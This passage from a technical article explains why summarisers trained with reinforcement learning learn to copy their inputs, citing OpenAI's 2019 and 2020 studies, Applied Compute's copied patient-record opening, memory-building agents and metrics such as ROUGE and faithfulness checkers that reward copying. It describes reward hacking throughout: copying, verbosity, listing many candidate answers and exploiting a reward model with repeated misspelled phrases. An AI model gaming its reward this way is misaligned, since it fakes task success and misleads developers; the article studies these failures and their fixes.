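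Huang, Xu and Li also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this concentration if the gap in reward is large enough compared with the penalty's coefficient, β. At the optimum, the odds of a copy against a note equal the starting odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where Δ is the copy's reward minus the note's.

Suppose the starting model copies one input in 1,000 and the reward gap is 0.06, as in the invented example. With raw rewards and β at 0.04, copies level off at less than half a per cent of outputs, and β must fall to about 0.0087 before they reach half. If GRPO divides the gap by a standard deviation of 0.042, copies reach half of outputs at a β of about 0.2. A strong penalty can hold back a behaviour that starts out rare and has only a small reward advantage, but how strong it must be depends on the details of the training method.

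### Readers that do worse with more text

The assumption of an ideal reader is the easiest to challenge. A real model may do worse with a long input than with a good note, even though the input contains more information. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by inserting irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. They also asked the models to recite the facts and question word for word, to check that they could still find them.

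When inputs were 30,000 tokens long, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 per cent. Accuracy also fell when the filler in the input was only blank space, and when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The length of the input therefore reduced accuracy, apart from any distraction caused by its content.

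The effect varied widely. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 87.8 to 80.8 per cent, but the model still got every sum right in a simpler addition task. Gemini's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 83.2 to 89.4 per cent. Claude 3.5's accuracy on four-option questions fell from 82.2 to 14.6 per cent, which is worse than guessing and may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. These are older models, and current ones may cope better with long inputs.

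If a reader does worse with the full text, a good note can score higher than a copy even when the reward doesn't penalise length. In the invented example, if the reader got only 80 per cent right with the full 2,000 tokens, the copy would score below a note that gave 84 per cent, and training would discourage copying. On Berthon and van der Schaar's student histories, Gemma did better from its own summary, while GPT-4o did better from the raw history.

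Even with a weak reader, the best output might still be a long extract, because the summariser has a reason to remove text that hinders the reader but no reason to remove text that is useless but harmless. The incentive to shorten can also weaken when developers replace the reader with a model that handles long inputs better, because a full copy then becomes more useful.

The reader can sometimes select the relevant evidence itself. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem, which improved its results on a long-input benchmark by up to 4 per cent. This is close to how the ideal reader writes its own summary, and it makes a separate summariser less useful.

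The data processing inequality also does not account for the work of drawing conclusions from a text. A patient's kidney test results over ten years contain everything needed to calculate how quickly the kidneys are failing. A note that states the rate adds no information in the technical sense, but it could help a reader that is bad at arithmetic. A summariser that calculates well can therefore beat a copy by making the information easier to use. A copy still wins when the reader can do this work itself, or when the questions mostly ask for facts stated in the text.

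### When the summariser cannot produce the full copy

A length limit shorter than the input prevents the summariser from copying the whole input, whatever the reward. But it doesn't encourage summaries shorter than the limit. For an ideal reader, another sentence never makes a summary worse, so summaries should tend to be as long as the limit allows.

However, the information argument doesn't favour prefix copying. Suppose the invented input has a budget of 200 tokens and its first 200 tokens let the reader get 50 per cent right. The good note gets 84 per cent in the same number of tokens, so the copied opening would have a strongly negative advantage in any group that contained both. If a summariser learns prefix copying anyway, its groups may have rarely contained good notes, or the reward may have barely distinguished good notes from the opening. The patient-record summariser that copied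 the first 256 tokens needs an explanation of this kind, because the explanation for full copies doesn't apply to it.

Even without a length budget, the summariser may never write a complete copy. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training cannot create a behaviour whose starting probability is zero. Language models give almost any text some small probability, but a copy that never appears in a sample earns no reward, so in practice training cannot create that behaviour either.

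Training can also approach a full copy gradually, even if no sample contains the whole input. If one note quotes a sentence that the other notes leave out, and that sentence answers one more question, the note gets a higher advantage. Later notes may quote that sentence more often, and some will add another. The process can stop early, because copying a paragraph that no question covers earns no reward. But copying everything is a simpler rule than working out which paragraphs matter, so it might spread to the paragraphs that no question covers too.

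Stöpler and colleagues' experiment fits the gradual account. With no penalty on length, the reader's score rose during training, and the average summary grew from about 50 per cent of the passage's length to more than 70 per cent. The summaries also became more similar to the passages, although the similarity measures depend partly on length. No model in the main experiment ended up copying the whole passage, but one in a preliminary experiment did.

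The summariser had only 60 million parameters, and the main runs lasted 240 steps. These runs used PPO, a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO. The experiment supports the prediction that summaries grow towards the input when the reward doesn't penalise length. It doesn't show whether they would eventually have reached it, or whether a much larger model would behave the same way.

### Length as part of the problem

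*Rate-distortion theory*, which *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) traces to Claude Shannon, describes compression as a trade-off between two quantities. The *rate* is the amount of information about the input that an encoding keeps, and the *distortion* is the error the encoding introduces. The theory describes how low the rate can be for a given level of distortion. Arda and Yener (2025) apply this to summaries in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*. A good summary has a low rate because it is concise and a low distortion because it keeps the main ideas. Their paper also gives an iterative algorithm for calculating the limits of the trade-off.

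The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, measures success by what the encoding reveals about a separate target. This suits a summariser trained on a downstream reward, since the target can be the reader's answer. *InftyThink+* (2026), on models that reason in stages and summarise their earlier reasoning as they go, defines the best summary in this way. With the question left out of the notation, the best summary minimises

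$$I(S;A) - \beta\, I(S;T)$$

The first term is the information the summary keeps about the input, and the second is the information it keeps about the answer. The weight β (unrelated to the KL coefficient) sets their relative importance, so a higher β favours keeping whatever might help with the answer over compression.

Without the compression term, the objective is only to maximise $I(S;T)$. By the data processing inequality, the full input is then a solution, as is any other text that keeps all the information about the answer, so no summary can score higher than a copy. The compression term is therefore part of the definition of the task, and a reward without it defines a different task that copying solves. In the invented example, λ plays a similar role, and raising it corresponds to lowering β.

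A penalty on tokens is slightly different from a penalty on information. Writing out the input twice instead of once doubles the number of tokens but leaves $I(S;A)$ unchanged, and dense abbreviations fit more information into fewer tokens. Token count is the natural quantity to penalise when the aim is to save space in a reader's context window.

Neither theory determines the right value of λ or β, which depends on how much accuracy the user would give up for a shorter text. A coding agent that has nearly run out of space might accept losing some details of its earlier work, whereas a hospital would have good reason to keep an extra line listing a patient's drug allergies.

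## Trained models that learned to copy

Two published accounts describe in detail summarisers that learned to copy during training. In 2019, OpenAI trained a model on people's judgements of its summaries, and it learned to copy whole sentences. In 2026, Applied Compute trained one on a frozen model's predictions, and it learned to copy the opening of a patient record. Both models copied only part of a typical input because a length limit stopped them from copying all of it.

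### Copied sentences at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the OpenAI experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset ("too long; didn't read", the label Reddit users put on their own short summaries). They cut each text to at most 500 tokens, and the model wrote summaries of up to 75 tokens.

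Paid labellers saw a text with four candidate summaries and picked the best one. The researchers used these choices to train a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts which summary a person would pick, and used its score as the summariser's reward. The main models used 60,000 human labels. During training, they kept collecting labels on the summariser's latest output and retrained the reward model 19 times. A KL penalty kept the summariser close to the original GPT-2.

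The trained model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles, although it had no built-in copying mechanism like the pointer-generator's. When a Reddit post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello", or a news article began with a label and a colon, the summary almost never started with those words. Ziegler and colleagues therefore call their models "smart copiers". But GPT-2 already skipped such preambles before this training, so they could not show that training with the reward model caused this.

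The table compares four versions of the model. Ziegler and colleagues judged accuracy themselves on 30 texts from each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it. The last two columns show how often a summary began with the first three words of its source.

| Version | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news | Copied first words, Reddit | Copied first words, news |
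|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 1.3% | 10.4% |
| Imitation of reference summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| Human feedback only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 28.3% | 77.6% |
| Imitation, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 7.9% | 16.6% |

Labellers liked the copied sentences. They preferred summaries from the model trained only on human feedback to the human-written reference summaries for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. But they preferred the output of a program that copies the first three sentences to the model's summaries for 55 per cent of posts and 60 per cent of articles.

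Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labellers had written instructions to look for useful summaries that stated the important points accurately, made sense on their own and added no information that was not in the text, but they had no instruction to penalise copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and because its copies were accurate, the labellers' choices reinforced copying. The versions that did more paraphrasing often did it badly, swapping names or merging sentences into false claims.

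Labellers also preferred the copies to summaries written by people, which accuracy alone does not explain. The other explanation is that checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, so labellers who mainly looked for copied text could work fast. Labels fed into training almost immediately, which made quality control difficult, and the team failed to catch this habit. Given four summaries, two of the paper's authors picked the same one about 60 per cent of the time, while an author and a labeller agreed less than half the time. Random choices would agree 25 per cent of the time.

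Training gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75, so competing summaries had similar lengths and the model could not gain much by writing more. It copied because copied sentences scored better than paraphrases of about the same length. A length penalty would have changed little, since it would have lowered every candidate's score by roughly the same amount.

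A model that had learned to imitate reference summaries before training on human feedback copied far less. It copied whole sentences only 6 per cent of the time on Reddit and 30 per cent on news, but it was much less accurate than the copying model. Labellers preferred the copying model for 80 per cent of posts and 74 per cent of articles. The model that began with imitation would therefore probably have earned a higher reward by copying more, but training did not lead it to do so.

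That fits the argument that training can only reinforce what a model samples, and the KL penalty would also have kept the model near its starting point. But this may not be the whole explanation, because the table shows that GPT-2 and the imitation-trained model copied their sources' first words about equally often before human feedback, yet the same kind of training produced very different results. Three copied words are only a rough sign of copied sentences, so the two models may have differed more than these figures suggest.

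### What OpenAI changed a year later

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's next attempt, a system that started by imitating reference summaries of Reddit posts. Its models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers avoided training on news because copying the first few sentences of an article already does very well. They also collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which gave them time to check the labellers' work.

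The labellers got much more guidance than those in 2019. They went through paid training, asked questions in a shared chat room and received regular feedback. Their instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, with conciseness fifth. Before comparing two summaries, they wrote down what they understood from each one without having seen the post, which briefly put them in the position of a real reader. The 2019 labellers could check a summary against its source but never had to rely on the summary.

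Agreement improved. On one set of comparisons between two summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the earlier four-way choices, because choosing at random between two summaries would give 50 per cent agreement.

Stiennon and colleagues then checked whether people preferred their models' summaries only because they were longer or copied more. Summaries had to be shorter than 48 tokens, and the trained models tended to write close to that limit. To separate quality from length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts which of two summaries people prefer, based on which system wrote each one and the ratio of their lengths. Adjusting for length lowered the models' preference rate by about 5 percentage points, but the larger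 model still beat the reference summaries about 65 per cent of the time.

The measure of copying was the longest series of word pairs that appears in the same order in both a summary and its source, gaps allowed, as a percentage of all the word pairs in the summary. Compared with imitation-trained models of the same size, human feedback went with less overlap in the 6.7-billion-parameter model and more in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On Reddit posts, the larger model's overlap was 46.0 per cent with human feedback and 48.9 per cent with imitation training, while the smaller model's was 53.3 and 49.0 per cent. On news articles, the corresponding figures were 51.2 and 56.9 per cent for the larger model, and 64.8 and 59.5 per cent for the smaller one.

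So the 2020 method did not remove the tendency to copy at every size, though the differences on Reddit were small. These figures cannot be compared with the 71 per cent from 2019, because that figure counts whole sentences, while the overlap measure also counts scattered word pairs.

Another check tested whether labellers favoured copied text when comparing two summaries from the same model. They chose the summary with more overlap 58 per cent of the time for the small imitation-trained model and 52.7 per cent of the time, close to chance, for the larger human-feedback model. The larger reward model was more clearly biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76 per cent of the time.

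Too much changed between 2019 and 2020 for the comparison to show what reduced the copying. The earlier experiment suggests that starting from imitation explains much of the reduction, since that change alone cut copied sentences on Reddit from 71 to 6 per cent. But the labellers' standards also seem to have shifted. In 2019, they preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the reference summary 97 per cent of the time, whereas in 2020 simple copying of this kind did poorly on Reddit.

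One post from the 2020 evaluation shows why. A 20-year-old asks how to make amends after forgetting to give a boss her schedule from a second job. The post's first two sentences say only how old she and her boss are and that she has two jobs. Used as a summary, those sentences scored 7 out of 7 for accuracy but 3 overall, because they leave out the mistake she is asking about, while the reference summary scored 6 overall. The comparison between the two years is not exact, because the 2020 team also removed very short and very long reference summaries from its data.

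On news articles, preferring copied text was often reasonable. Stiennon and colleagues reviewed 143 comparisons between an article's first three sentences and its reference summary. In 20, labellers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of those 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. News sites had written these references as highlights for people who had already seen the headline. Some of the preference for copying in 2019 may therefore reflect weak references rather than careless labelling.

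A flawed reward model does not always lead to copying, either. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser too hard against an earlier version of their reward model, the summariser repeated the same misspelled phrases, such as "stubbornly postponees", in summaries of unrelated posts. The reward model gave these summaries high scores, but people rated them poorly.

### Copied openings at Applied Compute

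Applied Compute replaced the human judge with a frozen language model. Its summariser, a version of the language model Qwen3, wrote notes on short stories, research papers and patient records. A length penalty pushed the notes to be up to 20 times shorter than the source.

Before rewarding correct answers to questions, the company tried a reward that needs no questions at all. The frozen model goes through the original document one token at a time. At each position it has the notes and all the preceding text, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The reward measures how much the notes raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, notes $S$ and a baseline $B$ (a reference summary or nothing), it is

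$$R_{\text{doc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\frac{P(x_i \mid S, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{P(x_i \mid B, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}$$

Good notes should make the whole document easier to predict, and according to the company this simple version already encouraged the summariser to keep useful facts. But copying part of the source was an easier way to raise the score, and the summariser learned to do that. Given one patient's record, a checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) consistently copied out the first 256 tokens. These include the patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis (liver cirrhosis), then the start of a letter that breaks off in the middle of a date.

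Shortening a record of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens by a factor of 20 would leave 500 to 1,000 tokens. A 256-token copy is well below that, so the length penalty did little to discourage copying.

### Why an average over tokens rewards a copied passage

According to Applied Compute, the cause was that a large gain on a few tokens counted as much as a small gain on most of them. Suppose a document has 5,000 tokens. One summary copies 250 of them, and each copied token gains 3 *nats*, the unit of the natural logarithm. A gain of 3 nats makes a token about 20 times as likely, for example raising its probability from just under 5 per cent to nearly 100. For simplicity, assume the other 4,750 tokens gain nothing. Another summary is a proper note that gains 0.1 nats on every token, making each about 10 per cent more likely. The copy's average gain is

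$$\frac{250 \times 3}{5{,}000} = 0.15$$

and the note's is 0.10, so the copy wins.

The copy gives the frozen model more information about the document than the note does, 750 nats in total against 500, so the reward ranks the two correctly by that measure. But the reward values every token equally, so "Dear colleague" counts as much as a drug dose. It maximises the information the summary keeps about its input, which the information bottleneck minimises, and it has no term for the answer.

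It also explains how a copied opening can score higher than a good note of the same length, which is hard to explain if the reward depends on answering questions about the whole record. Copying any passage would earn some reward, but the frozen model predicts each token from the text before it, so it has almost no context at the start of a document. The names, dates and identification numbers there are also hard to guess. Copying the opening therefore probably earns more than copying a passage from the middle, and the company notes that it also helps slightly with the rest of the document.

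Applied Compute's solution was to limit how much any single token can contribute. It passes each gain through the function tanh, which leaves small values almost unchanged but flattens out towards 1 for large ones, and clips the result. In the example, 3 nats become 0.995 and 0.1 nats stay at about 0.1:

| Summary | Average gain | Average after tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Copies 250 tokens, gaining 3 nats on each | 0.15 | 0.05 |
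| Gains 0.1 nats on all 5,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The note now receives twice the reward of the copy. The company reports that, with this change and the length penalty, the model no longer copies parts of the text outright.

Whether the note scores higher than the copy depends on the scale, the number each gain is divided by before tanh is applied. In this example, the note scores higher only if the scale is below about 2.3. With a scale of 5, a gain of 3 nats becomes 0.6, where the curve has barely begun to flatten, and the copy again scores higher, averaging about 0.027 against 0.020 for the note. Applied Compute describes its scale as small but gives no value.

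Even with a suitable scale, this reward favours notes that help a little everywhere, whether or not they help with anything a user needs to know.

### Rewarding answers instead of predictions

When questions about the documents are available, the reward can depend on them directly. Applied Compute first rewarded the summariser for raising the probability that the frozen model gave to the right option in multiple-choice questions. The summariser raised its score by adding vivid, unnecessary detail about the kinds of things the questions usually covered. The frozen model gave higher probabilities to answers it already had right, but its accuracy on validation documents did not improve.

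A reward based on the average gain in the probability of the right answer can favour notes that correct no mistakes. Suppose the frozen model already answers eight of ten questions correctly. One set of notes raises the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.90 on those eight questions and changes nothing else. The average gain across all ten questions is 0.24, but accuracy stays at 80 per cent. Another set raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.45 on only the two questions the model had been getting wrong, enough to overtake the best wrong option. Accuracy rises to 100 per cent, but the average gain is only 0.03, so the reward strongly favours the first set.

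Rewarding accuracy alone would solve this, but it makes learning slow. Notes that almost correct an answer would score the same as useless ones, so the summariser would get little guidance on how to improve. The final reward therefore adds a small bonus based on the *margin*, the log-probability of the right option minus that of the best wrong one:

$$R_{\text{mcq}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\Delta\,\text{correct}_i + \lambda\,\text{clip}(\Delta\,\text{margin}_i, -1, 1)\big]$$

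Δ is the change from the baseline, $\text{correct}_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ (about 0.1) weights the margin here, not length. Correcting an answer earns a full point, while added confidence can earn at most 0.1.

In the example, suppose the best wrong option falls from 0.20 to 0.05 on the eight easy questions and from 0.40 to 0.35 on the two hard ones. The notes that only add confidence now earn 0.08, and the notes that correct two answers earn about 0.21.

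The heart patient's abbreviated notes are an example of the style this reward can produce. Applied Compute also trained one summariser on a mixture of genres, including patents and government reports, and tested it on short stories, which were not in its training data. It did about as well as a version trained on them.

All of this comes from a company's post about its own product. The post includes the copied record, which is good evidence that the failure occurred. It omits the number of training runs that produced copying and the copy share before and after the fix. The only evidence it gives that the fix worked is the company's own statement.

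### Different judges, similar incentives

Copied text had a built-in advantage with both judges, although they worked very differently. OpenAI's labellers were people choosing among complete summaries, and a copied sentence was quick to verify and almost certain to be true. Applied Compute's frozen model assigned probabilities to tokens, and a copied passage raised the probability of the matching part of the document to nearly 1. Neither judge checked whether the summariser had selected the right material, and neither penalised word-for-word copying. Pham and colleagues found a similar incentive in long-form answers, where an automatic faithfulness checker rewards copied sentences because the source nearly always supports them.

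In both cases, the models learned to copy even though their output length was fixed or limited. The argument that a summariser gains by passing on its whole input applies when extra text carries no penalty. These models copied because the judge scored a copied passage higher than a rewritten one of similar length. A larger penalty on length might have made the copies shorter, but it would not have favoured careful notes over copies of the same length.

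Ziegler and colleagues' model varied which sentences it copied and often produced an accurate, readable summary. Applied Compute's checkpoint copied the same part of the record each time, and the company calls a summary of this kind useless. To reduce the copying, OpenAI changed the starting model and the way it worked with labellers, while Applied Compute kept its frozen judge and changed how the reward added up the judge's predictions.

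### Whole-input copying when the reward is question answering

Neither case directly tests whether a summariser rewarded for its reader's answers learns to copy its whole input. The closest match is the small model in Stöpler and colleagues' preliminary experiment, which ended up copying the whole passage. For larger models and longer inputs, the documented cases show only partial copying, and whole-input copying remains a prediction based on how the reward works.

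The closest larger-scale example is *Mem-α*, in which Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to build a memory from long conversations and documents. A frozen reader then answered questions using entries retrieved from that memory. Training raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.642, while the average memory grew from 3,900 to 7,900 tokens, compared with an average input of about 10,800 tokens.

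On passages from SQuAD, a dataset of factual questions about Wikipedia articles, the memory grew to 10,100 tokens for 10,600 tokens of input. On two classification datasets, it was slightly longer than the input. When the task was to summarise books, it was only 2,200 tokens long for about 15,400 tokens of input. This fits the argument that leaving out details is risky when any of them could be needed to answer a question, since a book summary does not need most of the book's details.

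The reward included a small term for compression, equal to 0.05 times the fraction by which the memory was shorter than the input. Cutting a memory from the full length of the input to half would add 0.025 to the reward, the same as a 2.5-point rise in accuracy. When Wang and colleagues removed the term, memories for books roughly doubled in length, but the average length across all datasets stayed at 7,900 tokens. Increasing the term's weight to 0.2 cut the average to 4,700 tokens but also lowered the score to 0.525.

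A memory can be as long as its input without being a copy of it. Wang and colleagues do not report how much of their memory is copied, but the entries they print from one conversation are short paraphrases. Their reader also receives only the entries a search retrieves for each question, so a long memory is less of a burden than a long summary that must be read in full.

LinkedIn's work on user profiles, *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, shows a similar growth in length. With no length limit, the profiles grew so quickly that the researchers stopped training early. They call this reward hacking and explain that a longer text is more likely to include something that helps the reader predict which jobs a person will apply for. Asking for brevity in the prompt slowed the growth, and a length penalty held the profiles at about 150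 tokens. They describe the problem as verbosity, which need not involve copying.

A question-answering reward can also lead to shortcuts other than copying. In *Cmprsr*, a model trained with this reward to shorten meeting transcripts learned to list many possible answers instead of compressing the text. *Cmprsr* replaced the reward with one that compares a summary written from the full transcript with one written from the shortened version.

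If the summariser knows the question in advance, it can write down the answer instead of a summary. *Thinking as Compression* (2026) guards against this by setting the reward to zero when the notes disclose the answer directly. When the summariser must write before it knows the question, copying is a more natural shortcut.

Some developers of agent memory use rewards to guard against copying. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) rewards compact memory "to prevent excessive copying", and *MemReader* (2026) rewards short output so that its model won't reproduce large parts of a conversation. These precautions are weaker evidence of copying than an observed case.

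## Why copying looks like success in average scores

Developers usually judge a summariser by averages over a test set. These measure how many questions the reader answers correctly from the summaries, how much the summaries overlap with reference summaries, how often the source supports them, or how highly people rate them. Copying can raise all of these averages. None of them measures how much shorter the text became, so a summariser that doesn't shorten the text at all can score as well as one that cuts a record to a twentieth of its length.

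### Reader accuracy

A summary seems to have kept everything that matters if the reader does nearly as well with it as with the full input. A copy of the whole input passes this test automatically because the reader gets the same text both times, so its score equals the identity baseline.

Copying up to a length limit is harder to spot, especially when inputs vary in length. Suppose an invented test set has 80 inputs of 400 tokens and 20 of 5,000, with an output limit of 500 tokens. One summariser, the copier, reproduces each input up to the limit. Another, the compressor, writes a proper note every time. The table shows the share of questions the reader gets right.

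| Text given to the reader | 80 short inputs | 20 long inputs | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copier's output | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.820 |
| Compressor's output | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.812 |

The copier's average is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, which is 91 per cent of the identity baseline and slightly better than the compressor's. On the long inputs, the only ones that need a summary, the copier scores 28 points lower than the compressor. The ranking also depends on how many long inputs the test set contains. If 23 of every hundred inputs were long instead of 20, the compressor would have the higher average.

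Total token counts don't reveal the copying either. The copier turns 132,000 input tokens into 42,000 output tokens, a length ratio of 0.32, which looks like respectable compression. The entire reduction comes from cutting off the last nine-tenths of the 20 long inputs.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a theoretical paper on compaction, objects more generally to this kind of score. Accuracy on the final task averages over the lost information without identifying what was lost, so a developer can't use it to predict which future question will fail.

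### Overlap with a reference summary

The word-overlap score ROUGE-1 has two components. *Recall* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary, and *precision* is the share of the summary's words that appear in the reference. Adding text can never lower recall, so no extract can beat the whole input on it. Researchers therefore moved to F1, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

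Copying the whole input gives a low F1 when the input is long. If a 60-word reference uses only words from a 1,000-word article, copying the article gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.06 and an F1 of 0.11. If the article has only 150 words, the copy's F1 is 0.57.

For comparison, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) reanalysed 16 summarisers in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, and the best reached 0.41 on news articles. They also had several systems write summaries of different lengths. Recall kept rising with length, even for a program that picked sentences at random. F1 rose steeply up to about 100 words and then declined slowly. The 16 summarisers' average lengths ranged from 43 to 85 words, where F1 is still rising. Over that range, the random program's F1 rose from 0.245 to 0.296 through length alone.

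Sun and colleagues corrected for length by dividing each system's F1 by that of random sentences of the same average length. This reverses the well-known result that an article's first three sentences outscore See and colleagues' pointer-generator model. The three copied sentences average 85 words, while the model's summaries average 62. After the correction, the copied sentences score 1.35 times as high as random ones, and the model's summaries score 1.40 times as high.

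Longer copied openings also score higher in headline writing. According to *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020), the usual baseline copies the first 8 words of a sentence, and copying about 18 instead raises its F1 by 4.2 points, even though the words are selected no better.

Scores based on meaning have a similar weakness. Sun and colleagues used five methods to turn summaries and references into vectors. With all five, the similarity between the two rose with summary length up to about 100 words. *SMART* (2022), which proposes a sentence-based metric, reports that automatic metrics in general rank extractive systems too high. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) proposes a score that rewards conciseness, but developers have to choose to use it.

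### Support and factual accuracy

Many evaluations ask whether the source supports what the summary says. Copied sentences nearly always pass, usually rightly. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) trained the same model on four sets of news headlines, sorted by how many of their words came from the source. From the most abstractive version to the most extractive, coverage (the share of a summary's words found in the source) rose from 0.50 to 0.87, and the share of judgements in which people called a summary faithful rose from 72 to 89 per cent.

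This makes improvements in faithfulness hard to interpret. Ladhak and colleagues tested two published methods for reducing false statements. Both raised the score but also copied more than the baseline, and neither consistently beat a model that had simply learned to copy the same amount. Faithfulness can also improve with less copying. Ladhak and colleagues chose the least extractive candidate that a trained checker accepted, which raised faithfulness from 83 to 86 per cent while coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

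Automatic checkers can exaggerate the advantage of copying. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) examined FactCC and DAE, two models trained to detect unsupported statements. The models' scores correlated at 0.36 and 0.38 with human judgements of faithfulness, but at 0.59 and 0.76 with density, which measures the length of copied fragments.

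Density alone ranked pairs of summarisers in the same order as human judges 81 per cent of the time, about as often as either checker did. Among summarisers that were faithful without copying much, both checkers agreed with human judges only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Newer checkers may rely less on overlap than these old ones, but even a perfect checker would give the highest score to a copy of the whole input.

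The company Vectara ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements. In the questions and answers published with its *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), Vectara acknowledges that a summariser that only copies and pastes would "absolutely" score 100 per cent, and says that summary quality needs a separate evaluation. That is a fair position for a test of factual consistency, but it would be a mistake to read the ranking as a list of the best summarisers.

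The leaderboard's original articles were mostly short, like the 80 short inputs in the invented example. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the median article was about 217 words long and a quarter were 42 words or fewer. GPT-4's summaries averaged 81 words in 2023, so many of the articles were shorter than a typical summary.

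Vectara has since replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones of up to 32,000 tokens. It now instructs models to keep summaries to no more than 20 per cent of the original length. The company publishes each model's average summary length beside the error rate, but does not factor summary length into the rate. Error rates tend to rise with article length, so this average, too, depends on the mix of inputs.

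Copied text isn't always faithful to its source. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examines five types of error in summaries made of extracted sentences. If a summary copies "He denied the charge" without the sentence before it, the reader may take "he" to mean the wrong person. A copy of the whole input avoids this problem because every sentence keeps its context, so it may score higher than even a careful selection of sentences on a test of whether the source supports the summary.

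### Human and model judges

In 2019, OpenAI's labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Longer texts also have an advantage with human judges. Sun and colleagues asked people to rate copied article openings of up to 50, 70, 90 or 110 words on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings for informativeness rose from 4.13 to 5.22 as the limit increased. The researchers also asked about verbosity, partly because that question might favour short summaries, but those ratings fell only from 4.58 to 4.32, where a higher number means less verbose.

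Part of the difficulty is that longer summaries do tell people more. In OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers judged how good each summary was for its length, and length then had no significant effect on the ratings.

Language models used as judges can also prefer longer text. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, tried to remove this effect before comparing summaries by people and models. They kept only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words, and asked the models for about 100 words. This left 562 of the original 4,000 articles, so controlling for length in this way can discard most of a dataset.

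### Training curves

Developers watch these averages during training. If copying helps the reader, the average reward rises as copying spreads, and so does accuracy on validation documents, which are kept out of training. Validation documents are good for detecting a model that has memorised its training set, but copying works just as well on documents the model has never seen. If validation uses the same reader, kind of questions and mix of document lengths as training, and also ignores summary length, its agreement with the reward is no evidence against copying.

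Suppose the compressor in the invented example gradually turned into the copier. Its average score would rise from 0.812 to 0.816 and then 0.820, while its score on long inputs fell from 0.78 to 0.64 and then 0.50. Anyone choosing a checkpoint by its average would pick the last one.

GRPO would not necessarily push a summariser that far, because the copied opening scores lower than the note within the groups for long inputs. A summariser that adapted to length would copy short inputs and compress long ones, and its average score would be 0.876.

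A summariser that learns to copy short inputs may also copy long ones. In groups that contain only copies and notes with fixed rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the copy's lead of 0.08 on a short input the same weight as its deficit of 0.28 on a long one. With four short inputs for every long one, most groups would reinforce copying. If the summariser could not adapt to length at all, long inputs would have to make up half the training set to stop training from favouring copying, compared with the 22 per cent at which the average scores are equal.

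Validation is more useful when it measures something the reward does not. Applied Compute, for example, rewarded its summariser for raising probabilities but validated it on accuracy. Plotting summary length would also show whether summaries were growing, as Wang and colleagues' memories did.

### Benchmarks that tolerate lost information

An average score can also hide a bad summary because the reader has ways to complete its task without relying on the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran four models as agents in OpenCode, an open-source program that gives a model tools and manages its history, and varied when and how compaction happened.

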